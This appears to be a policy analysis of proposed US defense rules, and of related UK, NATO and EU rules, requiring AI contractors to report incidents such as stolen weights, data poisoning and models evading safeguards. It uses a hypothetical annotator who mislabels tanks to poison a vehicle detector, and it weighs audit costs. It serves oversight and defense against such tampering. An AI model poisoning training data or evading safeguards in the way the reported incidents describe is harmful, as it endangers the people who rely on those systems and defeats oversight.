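The existing rule requires defense contractors to report cyber incidents, such as a network break-in at a data-labelling firm, within 72 hours. It might not cover an annotator who deliberately mislabels images of tanks through an authorised account. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a broader programme for the Pentagon in its draft of next year's defense authorization act.

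*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposed Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An "AI incident" would include any event in which a system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or declines materially in performance. An "AI vulnerability" would include any weakness that could compromise a system's integrity. One official would collect and analyse the reports and oversee repairs.

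The plan would reach further down the supply chain than section 1513, because it would protect disclosures by subcontractors "at any tier". An employee of the labelling firm who noticed that a colleague never drew boxes around painted tanks could tell the Pentagon without going through the prime contractor. However, the draft rules out adverse contract action only when it is taken because of a good-faith report "alone". Wiley considers that weak protection. A firm that reported its own poisoned labels could still lose the work because the labels were bad. It is also unclear who would have to report and who would only be allowed to.

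*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. The reporting programme can become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers agree on.

A Senate bill from October, sponsored by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, takes a different approach and concentrates on the largest suppliers. As Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more that also meet certain other conditions. They would have to disclose:

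- who has access to their models' weights and training
- any unauthorised access to their data or models, or sabotage of them
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked

The companies would report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding them material. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate and complete. A false certificate could support a fraud case even where failing to disclose the same problem might not.

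A bill that Gillibrand introduced in June has the same two time limits and lists data poisoning among the 72-hour incidents, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) that month proposed voluntary guidance on insider threats at AI contractors.

The October bill would help the army learn of tampering at a laboratory that sells it a language model. It would probably not help with the vehicle detector, because the labelling firm is far below the threshold and the laboratory that released the open-weight vision model may have no Pentagon contract.

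### Allied rules

Britain, NATO and the European Union have also set rules or principles for AI, but these put little direct pressure on a firm that labels military data. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, governs the ministry's own teams and affects a supplier when those teams write its requirements into a contract. DEFCON 658, Britain's standard cyber clause for defence suppliers, binds companies and passes down to subcontractors. Like its American counterpart, it mainly covers the protection of information.

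In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including that systems should be explainable and traceable. The principles are commitments by governments, so they don't bind a supplier until a national buyer turns them into contract terms.

The EU's AI Act binds companies directly, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would include the vehicle detector. The developer of a general-purpose language model also sold to civilians must publish a summary of the model's training content, but the summary would be too general to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

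None of these texts by itself obliges a military subcontractor to record who labelled a frame or to report suspected poisoning.

### What the duties cost

The Pentagon suspended outside assessments because it believed they were driving innovative companies out of defense work. The suspension memo called the burdens on contractors "significant and often prohibitive", according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put small businesses' compliance costs at more than $7 billion.

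PreVeil, a software company, estimates in its *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal* that an assessment alone costs a small or medium-sized firm $30,000 to $50,000, partly because every assessment needs three assessors regardless of the firm's size. A $40,000 assessment would cost the labelling firm a tenth of a $400,000 subcontract. The certificate would last three years and could serve other contracts, but a small firm might still choose commercial labelling work instead.

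Commercial laboratories worry more about disclosure than about the fee. They make most of their money outside defense contracts, so they can refuse terms that expose their methods. Wiley also expects that broad reporting rules could make contractors reluctant to show the government unfinished models, which would give testers less time to find problems.

Relying on suppliers' own word has a poor record. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, told the Pentagon that self-assessment by defense suppliers had already failed. It has an interest in outside assessments, but the Justice Department's settlements give its argument some support. Voluntary disclosure about AI has done no better. The Army dropped its request for AI bills of materials when companies objected, and some developers of leading models still disclose nothing about how they collected their data. Americans for Responsible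 Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement rules give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start.

Much of this cost comes from certifying a firm's whole computer network, from which the army learns little about the labels. A narrower contract could require individual logins, a signed hash for each batch, prompt reports of suspected tampering, and a second label from a different company on a random 5 percent of the frames. For the vehicle detector, the second company would relabel 1,000 of the 20,000 frames. If a saboteur had left the box off painted tanks in 200 frames, the sample would contain about ten of them. An annotator who is right 95 percent of the time would also make about 50 accidental errors in the sample, so a reviewer would have to check the disagreements and notice that ten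 of the missed tanks had the same pattern.
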